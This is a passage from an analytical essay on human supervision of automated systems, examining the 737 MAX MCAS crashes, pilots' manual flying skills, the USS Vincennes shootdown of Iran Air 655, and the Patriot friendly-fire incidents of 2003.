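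The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. A software function called MCAS moved the tailplane to push the nose down whenever one angle-of-attack sensor gave a high reading, and on both flights the sensor was wrong. Pilots could counter MCAS with a switch on the control column, but it started again a few seconds later. The Indonesian crew countered it more than twenty times before they lost control. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual, and its safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise the movement as a known fault and respond correctly within seconds. A committee of the US House of Representatives later reported that federal guidance allowed four seconds for this, and that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten in a simulator. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests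 had left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. The Ethiopian crew cut the power to the tailplane motor, as the procedure required, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tailplane back by hand.

These pilots all fought the automation until the end, so they did not trust it too much. They lacked information and time. The designers relied too heavily on the pilots as supervisors, much as the designers of the Chernobyl reactor had relied on its operators to watch the rod margin.

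### Do pilots lose the skill of flying by hand?

Bainbridge predicted that people who only monitor a machine would lose the ability to run it. Experiments with airline pilots partly support her. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected pilots fly a simulated landing approach by hand, without the guidance bars. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. The gap between the groups is consistent with fading skill, but the researchers compared existing groups, so other differences between the pilots may account for some of it.

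For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) put sixteen airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft quite well, even if they said they seldom practised. They had much more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument.

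If Casner's result holds generally, an hour of steering by hand will not prepare a pilot for a failure like the one on Air France 447, where the crew had to work out which instruments to believe. But the experiment tested only sixteen pilots and did not reproduce the shock of a real emergency. The Air France pilots had problems with steering as well as diagnosis, since their first mistake was a crude pull on the stick. An internal Air France safety review, cited by the BEA, had found that some long-haul pilots had poor flying skills, and also described weaknesses in understanding system failures.

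Pilots get little chance to practise flying by hand at cruising altitude. Only 1,000 feet may separate an airliner vertically from the next aircraft there, and the rules generally call for an autopilot to hold the height. Pilots therefore have to practise high-altitude flying in simulators, which reproduce a stall less faithfully than normal flight, and it is hard to surprise someone who has come for a lesson on stalls.

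### What regulators now advise

Regulators responded to these accidents with requirements and advice. Since 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots in simulators to recover from a full stall and to fly by hand at low speed, without reliable airspeed readings, and on instrument departures and arrivals. Such a rule would have covered both the Turkish captain's long gap in stall practice and the Air France crew's inexperience.

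Since 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions are suitable. Its advisory circular *Flightpath Management* (2022) covers manual flying, monitoring and the use of automation together, and treats them all as skills for airlines to teach and assess. The NTSB also asked Asiana to allow more manual flying, in training and with passengers on board. Flying by hand leaves a pilot less attention for everything else, and the second pilot has to watch the steering as well as the aircraft. Airlines therefore tend to keep this practice for good weather and quiet airspace, which excludes the conditions in which a real takeover is most likely.

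Airlines now usually call the second pilot the "pilot monitoring"; the BEA's report used the older term, "pilot not flying". The new name makes watching a duty, but it doesn't free the pilot's attention for it. *A Practical Guide for Improving Flight Path Monitoring* (2014), from a working group led by the Flight Safety Foundation, gives more useful advice. It recommends identifying the parts of a flight when the crew would have least time to recover from a deviation, and moving paperwork, checklists and radio calls out of them where possible. On the Turkish flight, the captain began the landing checklist below 900 feet, and the message to the cabin crew came about four minutes later than normal. If the crew had done both tasks earlier, the three pilots would have had little to do except watch the approach.

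This answers Dekker's objection better than a call for vigilance does, because it demands less of a pilot's attention and doesn't assume the pilot has more to give. It still depends on the crew following the plan when a controller gives them a short approach. The design fault needs a separate fix, such as an autothrottle that compares both altimeters before it closes the throttles.

### The safety record

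Flying became far safer over the decades when airlines automated their cockpits. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?*, estimated the worldwide risk of dying in an airline accident or attack at one in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 and one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk fell by a factor of about 39, even though the later period includes both 737 MAX crashes.

 

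Automation is part of the reason flying has become safer, but nobody can say exactly how much it contributed, because engines and weather forecasts improved over the same decades and new warning systems alerted crews to high ground and other aircraft. After the Asiana investigation, the NTSB's acting chairman said that "automation has made aviation safer", in the same statement that criticised the crew for relying on it. Accident reports alone would give a worse impression of automation, because investigators study the flights on which it failed and don't write reports on the flights on which it worked.

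The good record also gives pilots little practice. According to the BEA, an airline pilot is unlikely to come close to a stall more than a few times in a career after initial training, so simulators have to provide nearly all the experience the pilot will need to handle one.

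## USS Vincennes, 1988: correct data, wrong conclusion

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving toward them. The ship's radar and computers tracked the airliner's height, speed and course correctly from take-off until the missiles hit it, whereas the automation on the Turkish flight near Amsterdam had received false readings from a faulty altimeter.

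Most of the evidence comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. His team had the ship's data tapes, so they could compare what the system recorded with what the crew remembered.

### What Aegis did and what it left to the crew

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that combines radar, computers, displays and missiles. The Navy still uses it, including on USS Gettysburg, which shot down an American jet in 2024. Aegis could follow several hundred contacts at once. It gave each one a track number, calculated its course, speed and altitude, and exchanged this information with other ships over a data link.

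Aegis did not identify aircraft types, and its radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. The crew had to infer what a contact was from its route, behaviour, any radar it was using and its replies to *identification friend or foe* (IFF), a radio system that queries an aircraft's transponder. Civil and military aircraft both reply in what the Navy calls Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The crew had intelligence that Iranian F-14s replied in Mode II with the code 1100.

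In the ship's control room, large screens showed a map with a symbol for each contact but could not show altitude. Someone had to select the aircraft at a console and read its altitude from a small panel of figures. The captain, Will Rogers, did not normally use his own panel, because he thought his operators were better trained to read theirs.

Rogers had moved his most trusted air-warfare officer to the seat beside him as an adviser. An inexperienced officer took over the post that normally coordinated the ship's air defence. General George Crist, who headed the regional command, later wrote that this change had in effect removed a double check on the operators' reports.

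### Why the crew feared waiting too long

In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark in the Gulf with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The Stark's crew never fired at the jet. Afterwards the Navy revised its rules of engagement to stress that captains did not have to wait to be fired on before shooting. Fogarty listed the attack on the Stark among the reasons for Rogers's decision.

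About a week before the shootdown, Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used, and intelligence reports had warned of a possible attack over the 4 July weekend. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a historical account published by the Navy, the Americans had no intelligence that Iran had fitted its F-14s with anti-ship missiles, but they thought it possible.

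On the morning of 3 July, an Iranian speedboat fired near the Vincennes's helicopter. Cox thinks the short burst was probably a warning. Rogers went after the boats at high speed, crossed into Iranian waters and opened fire at 6:43 GMT. The airliner took off four minutes later.

### From take-off to launch

The distances below are in nautical miles, and the heights are the ones that Aegis recorded.

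| Time (GMT) | Distance and height | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 6:47 | 47 miles, 900 ft | Iran Air 655 left Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. An operator labelled it "unknown assumed enemy", as standing orders required for all aircraft coming from Iran |
| 6:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 ft | Aegis changed its track number from 4474 to 4131 |
| 6:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 ft | An operator announced a possible F-14. A gun jammed, and the ship turned so hard that books and equipment fell off the consoles |
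| 6:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 ft | The ship told the task force commander that it would fire at 20 miles unless the "F-14" turned away. He agreed, but said to warn it first |
| 6:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 ft | Rogers held his fire, partly because the aircraft was not using a fighter's radar |
| 6:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 ft | Late in this minute, the captain began to hear that the aircraft was descending |
| 6:54:05 | about 12 miles, 12,500 ft | Rogers turned the firing key |
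| 6:54:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 ft | The first of two missiles left the ship |
| 6:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 ft | The first missile hit the airliner |

The report of an F-14 came from a mistake in using the IFF equipment. One operator had a separate panel that received replies from a small area around an aircraft he had selected. He had to move the area by hand to keep it on the aircraft, but he left it over the airfield for almost 90 seconds. By 6:50 the airliner was about 13 miles closer to the ship. Investigators concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the Mode II reply, since a layer of air over the sea was carrying radio signals unusually far that day. The main Aegis system never linked that reply to the airliner and recorded only the airliner's correct Mode III code.

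An operator also checked the airline schedules but overlooked the flight. Cox attributes this partly to the dark room, a difference in time zones and the flight's late departure. At about 6:51 an officer behind Rogers jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard.

The ship broadcast repeated warnings on a military and a civilian distress frequency, but the airliner never answered. Some warnings addressed an "Iranian fighter" or an "Iranian F-14", so an airline pilot who heard them would have had little reason to think they were for him. The investigators thought the airliner's pilot was probably too busy talking to air traffic controllers to monitor the civilian distress frequency. Each American ship in the Gulf had only one radio for civilian frequencies, and changing its preset channels could take more than an hour.

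Meanwhile, the crew member who relayed information about air contacts had become convinced that the aircraft was an F-14. He broke in on the crew's voice circuit whenever he could, in case Captain Rogers was forgetting about it, and by the end he was shouting. When he reported that the aircraft was descending, the air-warfare adviser passed this on to Rogers. Crist wrote that a quick look at the panel in front of the adviser would have shown that the aircraft was climbing.

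Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the threat and deciding to fire, and he spent most of that time dealing with the boats.

### A different judgement aboard USS Sides

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft. Its captain, David Carlson, heard that the Vincennes had identified it as an F-14. His ship locked its missile radar onto the aircraft. A fighter pilot should have reacted, but the aircraft flew on, climbing steadily and emitting no fighter radar signals. According to Cox, Carlson concluded that it was an airliner. The U.S. Department of Defense report records only that he judged it was not a threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship.

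This shows that a crew with less advanced equipment could reach the right answer in the same few minutes. But the Sides was not fighting speedboats, and the aircraft was not heading straight for it, so wrongly judging the aircraft harmless would have put Carlson's ship at less risk than Rogers's.

Carlson did not tell the crew of the Vincennes what he thought, because he assumed that its Aegis radar gave Rogers a better picture than his own. Two of his operators had also identified the aircraft as an airliner. They said they had told the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, but he did not remember hearing it.

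### The track number that changed hands

In her Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, Dotterway (1992) examines an explanation Rogers gave her in interviews for the reported descent. Aegis had first given the airliner the track number 4474. When the Sides reported the same aircraft as 4131, Aegis matched the two and switched to 4131 without alerting anyone. Another ship then happened to give 4474 to an American A-6 attack jet over the Gulf of Oman.

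Rogers said he asked "What is 4474 doing?" when the airliner was about 20 miles away. Someone typed in the airliner's old number and told him that the aircraft was descending at 459 knots, which was true of the A-6.

The tapes give this account some support. At 6:52 an operator on the Vincennes called up track 4474 for five seconds, which was then 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the supposed F-14 flying at 445 and 450 knots, but the airliner never exceeded 385 knots.

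However, the system dropped track 4474 about forty seconds after the operator looked at it. By Fogarty's timing, this was probably before the captain heard the first reports of a descent, although some of the crew remembered a descent earlier. Dotterway also excluded the memories that matched the airliner's climb from the analysis, which made the rest look more like memories of a single descending aircraft. Nobody had recorded the internal voice circuit, so the tapes cannot show whether Rogers asked the question or what answer he received.

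Cox presents the track-number mix-up as fact, whereas Fogarty concluded that no such confusion had occurred on the data link. The mix-up remains a plausible contributing cause, but the evidence is too weak to treat it as established.

### Did stress make the crew misread good data?

Fogarty could not reconcile the crew's memories with the tapes, so he asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for help. With their advice, he concluded that stress, fixation on a task and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role. Once the crew member relaying information believed that an F-14 was attacking, he may have interpreted what he saw to fit that belief. The medical team called this "scenario fulfillment".

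The crew had good reason to expect an attack, and the false IFF reply seemed to confirm it. Their memories were unreliable. Several people remembered the aircraft at around 7,800 feet when the missiles were launched or hit, but it reached that height only about 33 seconds after the first hit, as it fell. Airline pilots in an earlier experiment had similarly remembered signs of an engine fire that never appeared.

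The timing of the errors fits "scenario fulfillment" less well. The captain received correct heights until the airliner was about 15 miles away, more than three minutes after the announcement of an F-14. If the belief that it was an F-14 had been enough to distort the crew's readings, the errors should have started sooner. Rising stress could explain the delay, but "scenario fulfillment" can describe almost any mistake that matches what someone expected, much like "complacency" in the accident reports that Dekker criticised.

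Fogarty also suggested a simpler explanation. The crew member may have called out only the distance, which others took for altitude, or he may have mixed up the two figures on his panel. At 12 miles, the airliner was at about 12,000 feet, so anyone who heard "twelve, eleven, ten" could have thought it was losing a thousand feet with each call. He remembered it being at 10,000 feet at 10 miles, as we would expect if he had confused the figures. Stress makes such a slip more likely, but it could have happened without him unconsciously altering the evidence.

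### Did the crew defer to the computer?

Later writers have cited the Vincennes as a case of automation bias. P. W. Singer, in *Wired for War* (2009), wrote that the computer had marked the airliner as an F-14 and that nobody in the control room was willing to challenge it.

The record contradicts much of this. A crew member, not Aegis, attached the F-14 label to the symbol on the large screen, after another had announced the false IFF reply. Aegis's own data showed only the correct civilian code and a steady climb. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. The crew would have been more likely to spare the airliner if they had been more inclined to trust the computer's data over their colleagues' reports.

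The inexperienced air-defence officer kept pressing the wrong buttons, and another operator asked more than twenty times for a radar to guide the missiles before the officer completed the sequence correctly. Aegis did not prompt the crew to fire or give them a wrong instruction to follow, so the launch was not a commission error.

The crew mostly trusted each other. The air-warfare adviser told the investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended this trust because a captain in battle cannot check every figure himself. But the adviser had less excuse than the captain, because the correct altitude was on a panel in front of him and he could have checked it in seconds.

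A narrower claim of automation bias is more plausible. The IFF operator assumed that the reply on his panel came from the aircraft he had selected, and did not check which area the panel was receiving from. People outside the ship also put too much faith in Aegis. Carlson kept quiet because he assumed that the Vincennes had better information. Fogarty listed confidence in Aegis among the reasons the task force commander approved the launch, although the commander had no live data to check the crew's report against. Carlson and the commander trusted equipment that was working well, without knowing that the crew was reporting something different from what it showed.

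### Did the design make the mistake likely?

*Machine Failing*, a 2024 article in the Texas National Security Review, traces the accident back to the development of Aegis in the 1970s. It argues that military software often causes accidents because contractors settle the design before users have had much say. By the time they test the system, correcting a bad display is too expensive. The article applies the same argument to the Patriot air defence batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

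One of its main witnesses is Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis. Jaffe had served on ships with earlier versions of such systems during the Vietnam War. He wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, and he ended up shouting at his boss about it. RCA left the indicator out, so operators had to compare altitudes taken at different times and work out the change themselves.

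The airliner's climb was hard to notice from the altitude readout. Between 6:54:00 and the launch 22 seconds later, the plane rose from 12,370 to 12,950 feet, or about 26 feet a second. An operator who looked twice, five seconds apart, would have seen a five-digit number change by about 130. An arrow pointing up would have been much easier to read in a noisy room.

The Navy's tests were also undemanding. The General Accounting Office, which audits spending for Congress, found that crews could guess roughly when test threats would come and from where. It did its interviews before the shootdown and released its report three weeks after, so hindsight is unlikely to have shaped the interviews.

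Other parts of the display could mislead too. The airliner was flying about three miles from the centre of a 20-mile-wide corridor, but the large screen showed the corridor as a single line. Rogers found the aircraft's distance from the centre suspicious because he had seen airliners fly exactly along the line. Even the official inquiry recommended adding an option to show height on the large screens and making the IFF panel's listening area follow the selected aircraft.

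Still, the correct height was available on several consoles, and the crew read it correctly for most of the flight. The reports of a descent seem to have been wrong by thousands of feet, so a look at the panel should have cast doubt on them even without a climb indicator. If an operator had called up the A-6 by mistake, a climb indicator would have correctly shown that plane descending and made the error more convincing. In that case, the crew needed an alert that the track number had changed.

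Jaffe's story also only partly supports the article's explanation. According to the article, RCA's contact with the Navy on the requirements consisted of little more than a document and a meeting lasting a few hours. But Jaffe had used similar equipment in combat and raised this problem while there was still time to fix it. His managers could have listened to him even under the rigid procedure the article criticises.

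The design explanation shows better than the others how one careless moment with the IFF panel could produce a false F-14 identification. It does less to explain why an experienced adviser accepted a report he could have checked immediately.

### Would the right height have stopped the launch?

Crowe thought it probably would not have. Without the F-14 label, he argued, the crew would still have faced an unidentified aircraft coming straight at them from a military airfield and ignoring their warnings. An attacker could fly in an airline corridor and use a civilian IFF code. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reports that Frank Carlucci, the defence secretary, took a similar view, saying that the errors, even taken together, did not decisively change the picture. He disciplined nobody and dropped a letter of censure that Fogarty's team had recommended for the air-warfare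 officer.

Crist disagreed about the descent, writing that the last report of it "may have been pivotal". Fogarty's findings tend to support Crist's view, since they describe altitude as one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent. Rogers had already held his fire once, at 20 miles, so he was at least willing to wait for better evidence.

If Crowe was right, the crew's misreading matters less than the circumstances that left them so little time, including Rogers's decision to chase the boats into Iranian waters and a standing order to treat every aircraft from Iran as a possible enemy. Cox reports that some other naval officers, including captains who had correctly identified the airliner, thought Rogers's aggressiveness had created the situation. The Pentagon mostly blamed Iran for letting an airliner fly into a battle, a conclusion in which it had an obvious interest.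 Iran called the shootdown deliberate.

### Research on decisions under stress

Fogarty recommended further study of how combat stress affects people on ships with complex equipment. In 1990 the Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS, which worked on displays and training.

Jeffrey Morrison and colleagues at a Navy laboratory in San Diego built an experimental display to help commanders judge whether an aircraft was a threat. It plotted the aircraft's recent height and distance, so a climb would appear as a rising line. Another part of the screen listed the evidence for and against the view that the aircraft was hostile, and the assumptions behind that view. On the Vincennes, such a list could have shown the civilian IFF code and the steady climb alongside the unanswered warnings.

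The researchers tested the display with eight teams of experienced officers in simulated encounters. Teams using it spent less time asking each other to clarify the situation, identified more of the important contacts early, and took more defensive measures against real threats. These results are encouraging, but they come from a small group in a simulator. The display also would not have protected a crew that had selected the wrong aircraft, because it would have summarized the data for that aircraft.

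The training research addressed how crews share information. In *Adaptive Team Coordination* (1999), Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty describe teaching naval teams to recognise signs of stress in one another and to offer information before anyone asked for it. Some leaders also learned to give short, regular summaries of the situation. In simulated battles, the trained teams did better than they had before the training, and better than teams without it.

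A regular summary might have helped on the Vincennes by giving the officer who suspected an airliner a natural moment to press his point. Volunteering information can help or harm. The man who reported the descent was already speaking up at every opportunity to keep his captain from losing track of the aircraft. His reports could help the crew only if one of them also checked the altitude he was giving.

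## Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003: operators trained to trust the system

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army crews operating Patriot, a ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and at other missiles, shot down two friendly aircraft. They destroyed a British Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. Their computers had classified both aircraft as enemy missiles, whereas the computers on the Vincennes had correctly tracked the airliner that its crew shot down.

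### How a battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control van with two operators inside. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) describes how it works. The radar tracks objects in the air, and a computer calculates each one's height, speed and path to classify it as an aircraft or a particular type of missile. The system also sends identification friend or foe (IFF) queries, which friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The operators see the result as a symbol on a screen.

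The operators then add whatever they know from outside the system, such as reports of friendly aircraft nearby, and apply the rules of engagement. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it (management by consent), whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it (management by exception). In both modes, an operator can abort a missile in flight.

John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for over 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly there, and in a nuclear war a mistaken launch would have been a minor concern. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among aircraft of all kinds, where objects are much easier to misidentify. When the Army fielded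 Patriot in 1984, its guidance was that crews should not use the automatic mode.

That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles. People cannot carry out every step of intercepting a ballistic missile in the time available, so crews switched to automatic mode. Hawley writes that the Army came home "very full of itself" about Patriot, then cut crews' training and gave the job to less experienced people. Patriot's success was doubtful. President George H. W. Bush said it had shot down 41 of 42 Scuds, but according to Technology Review, a congressional investigation concluded in 1992 that it had downed at most four of 47.

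### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to a base in Kuwait at night. As it began to descend, a battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The symbol on the screen showed it heading straight for the battery, and the aircraft did not respond to the IFF query. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and hit it at about 18,000 feet.

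The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, lists eight contributory factors. One was the Patriot computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile. They covered the many types in use around the world, when they should have reflected what Iraq was known to have, and they were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado.

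Identification friend or foe (IFF) failed on both the Tornado and the Patriot battery. The battery could send encrypted queries, but the aircraft's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power, that gave the airmen no warning. Ground crew had found the transponder working before the engines started, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the flight. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, which nobody had loaded into the battery. The inquiry thought the missing code made the accident more likely, although a transponder without power would not have answered in that code either.

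The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they had no data link to show them the other aircraft in the area. The inquiry thought a fuller picture would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army trained crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and had given this crew little preparation for spotting false alarms. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives a decision time of less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. The one-minute figure, from the British inquiry,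 deserves more weight because the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from American witnesses.

The case against the crew is weak by the test for over-trust. The unanswered query was consistent with the symbol, and the crew had almost nothing else to check. Waiting would have given them better evidence, but it could have killed them if the anti-radiation missile had been real. The people who trained crews to trust the classification, and who sent a battery to war without its data link, had much more time than the crew did to think about what could go wrong.

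The American account put more emphasis on the aircraft. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew. Five of the eight factors identified by the British inquiry concern the American battery, but the inquiry also criticised the Tornado's transponder, its route and the instructions given to aircrew.

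### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch, so they told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. A battery in automatic mode then could not fire until someone switched a launcher to ready.

According to Hawley, on 2 April radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The officer had made a mode error, either not knowing which mode the batteries were in or forgetting it under pressure. The standby rule had made this error easy, because an order that sounded like preparation now caused the launchers to fire.

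The battery launched two interceptors of a new type, which use their own radar to find the target in the last part of the flight. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptors hit Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18. White radioed that he had seen the launches and tried to evade the missiles. His father said the missiles destroyed the plane in less than ten seconds, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.

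Central Command gave a somewhat different explanation. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), it found that operators had mistaken the aircraft itself for a missile. One battery reported a missile to the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery reported a missile heading toward it. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The Post writes that the centre then ordered the launch. NBC News, quoting the findings, writes that the centre ordered the battery to "launch status" and that someone violated the procedures for this. NBC's version fits Hawley's account better.

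Agreement between two batteries is strong evidence only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and longtime critic of Patriot, suggested to Technology Review that batteries placed close together had picked up each other's radar signals. This could have created false targets, which the computers then matched to real aircraft. The television station CBS-11 reported that Patriot crews had seen hundreds of false missile tracks during the war. If Postol was right, both batteries' reports may have come from the same fault. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once.

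An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missiles in flight, but Central Command disciplined nobody. Hawley calls the recommendation hindsight bias. If White's father had the timing right, the officer had only a few seconds to realise that the battery had fired and that the target was wrong.

In the war's third friendly-fire incident involving Patriot, on 24 March, a US F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot radar because he believed it had targeted his plane. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

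### Two out of eleven

Hawley counted 11 Patriot engagements by US units during the invasion, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Friendly aircraft made up 18% of the engagements, which the Army considered unacceptable.

We can infer little from the figure about how Patriot would perform in another war. It would have been 10% with one fewer shootdown and 25% with one more. If we treat the engagements as independent trials with a fixed chance of error, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%.

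The share of engagements that are mistakes also depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot crews shot down about one aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. If that rate stayed the same and crews also fired at every real missile, two of 11 engagements would be mistakes when the enemy fired nine missiles. With 900 missiles, the share would fall to two of 902, or 0.2%, even though the equipment and crews were no better.

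For the same reason, operators should doubt a missile symbol more when missiles are rare. The board criticised Patriot because its operating procedures were "largely automatic" and its operators had learned to trust the software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

The board still judged Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success", because it had stopped at least eight of the nine ballistic missiles and probably the ninth. But it found that the encrypted IFF system had "performed very poorly". Training exercises had shown this before the war, and the board was puzzled that nobody had had the will to fix it. It described a Patriot battery as often "very much alone", with poor links to the other systems that were tracking friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control and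 setting aside safe corridors for returning aircraft.

### What Hawley's team found

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, head of the Army's air defence branch, asked the Army Research Laboratory for help. He described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley recalls in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that Vane worried about crews' "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation".

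Hawley's team read the investigations, interviewed people and watched crews train, and largely agreed with Vane. The phrase therefore began as the general's suspicion and later became the team's finding. Hawley also had a stake in the answer because he had warned the Army about the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. Unlike the experiments on complacency, the team's study did not measure how often crews checked the computer.

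Its evidence about the organisation is stronger. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified aircraft. The developers did not fully fix the problem, and operators' training did not cover it. Instructors taught crews to fight air battles much as they taught them to set up the equipment, as a sequence of steps to perform correctly. The Army's own investigators criticised these "rote drills", which a crew could master without ever having to decide that the computer was wrong.

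Hawley's team called the result automation bias but was careful not to blame the crews too much. The operators had relied on the system because their Army instructors told them to, and nobody had told them about the failed tests, whereas automation bias is usually pictured as a lapse by someone who knows better. A warning to be more vigilant would have contradicted the rest of their training.

### When a supervised system becomes automatic

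Hawley argues that an automated system becomes fully automatic in practice when its crew is poorly trained, whatever mode it is in. Requiring an operator's approval prevents a mistaken launch only if the operator sometimes refuses. The chance of firing at a particular friendly aircraft is roughly

chance that the computer misclassifies it × chance that the operator approves anyway.

If operators catch nine out of ten misclassifications, requiring their approval cuts the risk by 90%. If they approve whatever the screen shows, it doesn't reduce the risk at all, and semi-automatic mode is slower than automatic mode but just as dangerous.

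Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. The British inquiry's account, in which the Patriot crew launched the missile that hit the Tornado, is consistent with this. In a 2018 study of autonomous weapons, CNA, an American military research organisation, warns more generally against relying solely on human control of the trigger to protect civilians.

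US policy requires "positive human control" of such weapons. Hawley complains that officials consider the requirement met even with little more than "a warm body" at the controls. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, propose a stricter standard, under which operators must decide to fire through conscious problem solving and not simply accept the system's recommendation.

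Training alone cannot meet that standard. An expert crew in the Tornado battery's position would have seen the same symbol and, like the actual crew, received no transponder reply. They might have questioned the classification sooner, but they would still have had no data link. Hawley and colleagues accept this and say that crews need both an adequate picture of the situation and the expertise to understand it. By 2017 Hawley was unsure what adequate training would mean, and called reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation" in many respects.

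He does not want people to approve every shot. If dozens of ballistic missiles arrive at once, operators who check each one will fall behind, and some missiles will get through.

### What changed and what slipped back

As a first remedy after the F/A-18 loss, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. There is often too little time to get permission before a ballistic missile lands, so Hawley thought the rule had in effect taken Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the rule was never tested. The Air Force still held authority over Patriot fire when Hawley wrote in 2017.

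The Army later replaced the standby arrangement with a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. This gave commanders the second check they had wanted, and making a battery ready no longer caused it to fire.

The Army also accepted in its training that Patriot could be wrong, added situations like those of 2003 to its courses, and taught operators how to query the system about a classification. Hawley's team worked with the Army's air defence school to demonstrate a course built on deliberate practice, in which experts coached crews through difficult cases, and the results were good. Units could then get the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important.

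The Army had concluded that two people in a van could no longer run an air battle, so in 2006 it tested a larger command post together with new Patriot software. The test unit completed its scheduled training but did not reach the expected standard. Mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. After a later test, the Pentagon's testing chief said Patriot needed a level of expertise that "exceeds the current Army training standard".

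Hawley reported in 2017 that training courses were not much longer than before, and that crews still made similar errors when a test departed from its script. The Army also kept moving operators to other jobs before they became proficient. Hawley thought that even competence took several years of full-time work. He was judging how the Army had treated his own advice, but the testing chief's remark supports him on training.

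In March 2026 three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait in apparent friendly fire. US officials at first blamed Kuwaiti air defences, but The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) cites a later Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. The incident therefore does not show whether Patriot crews have improved.

### The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

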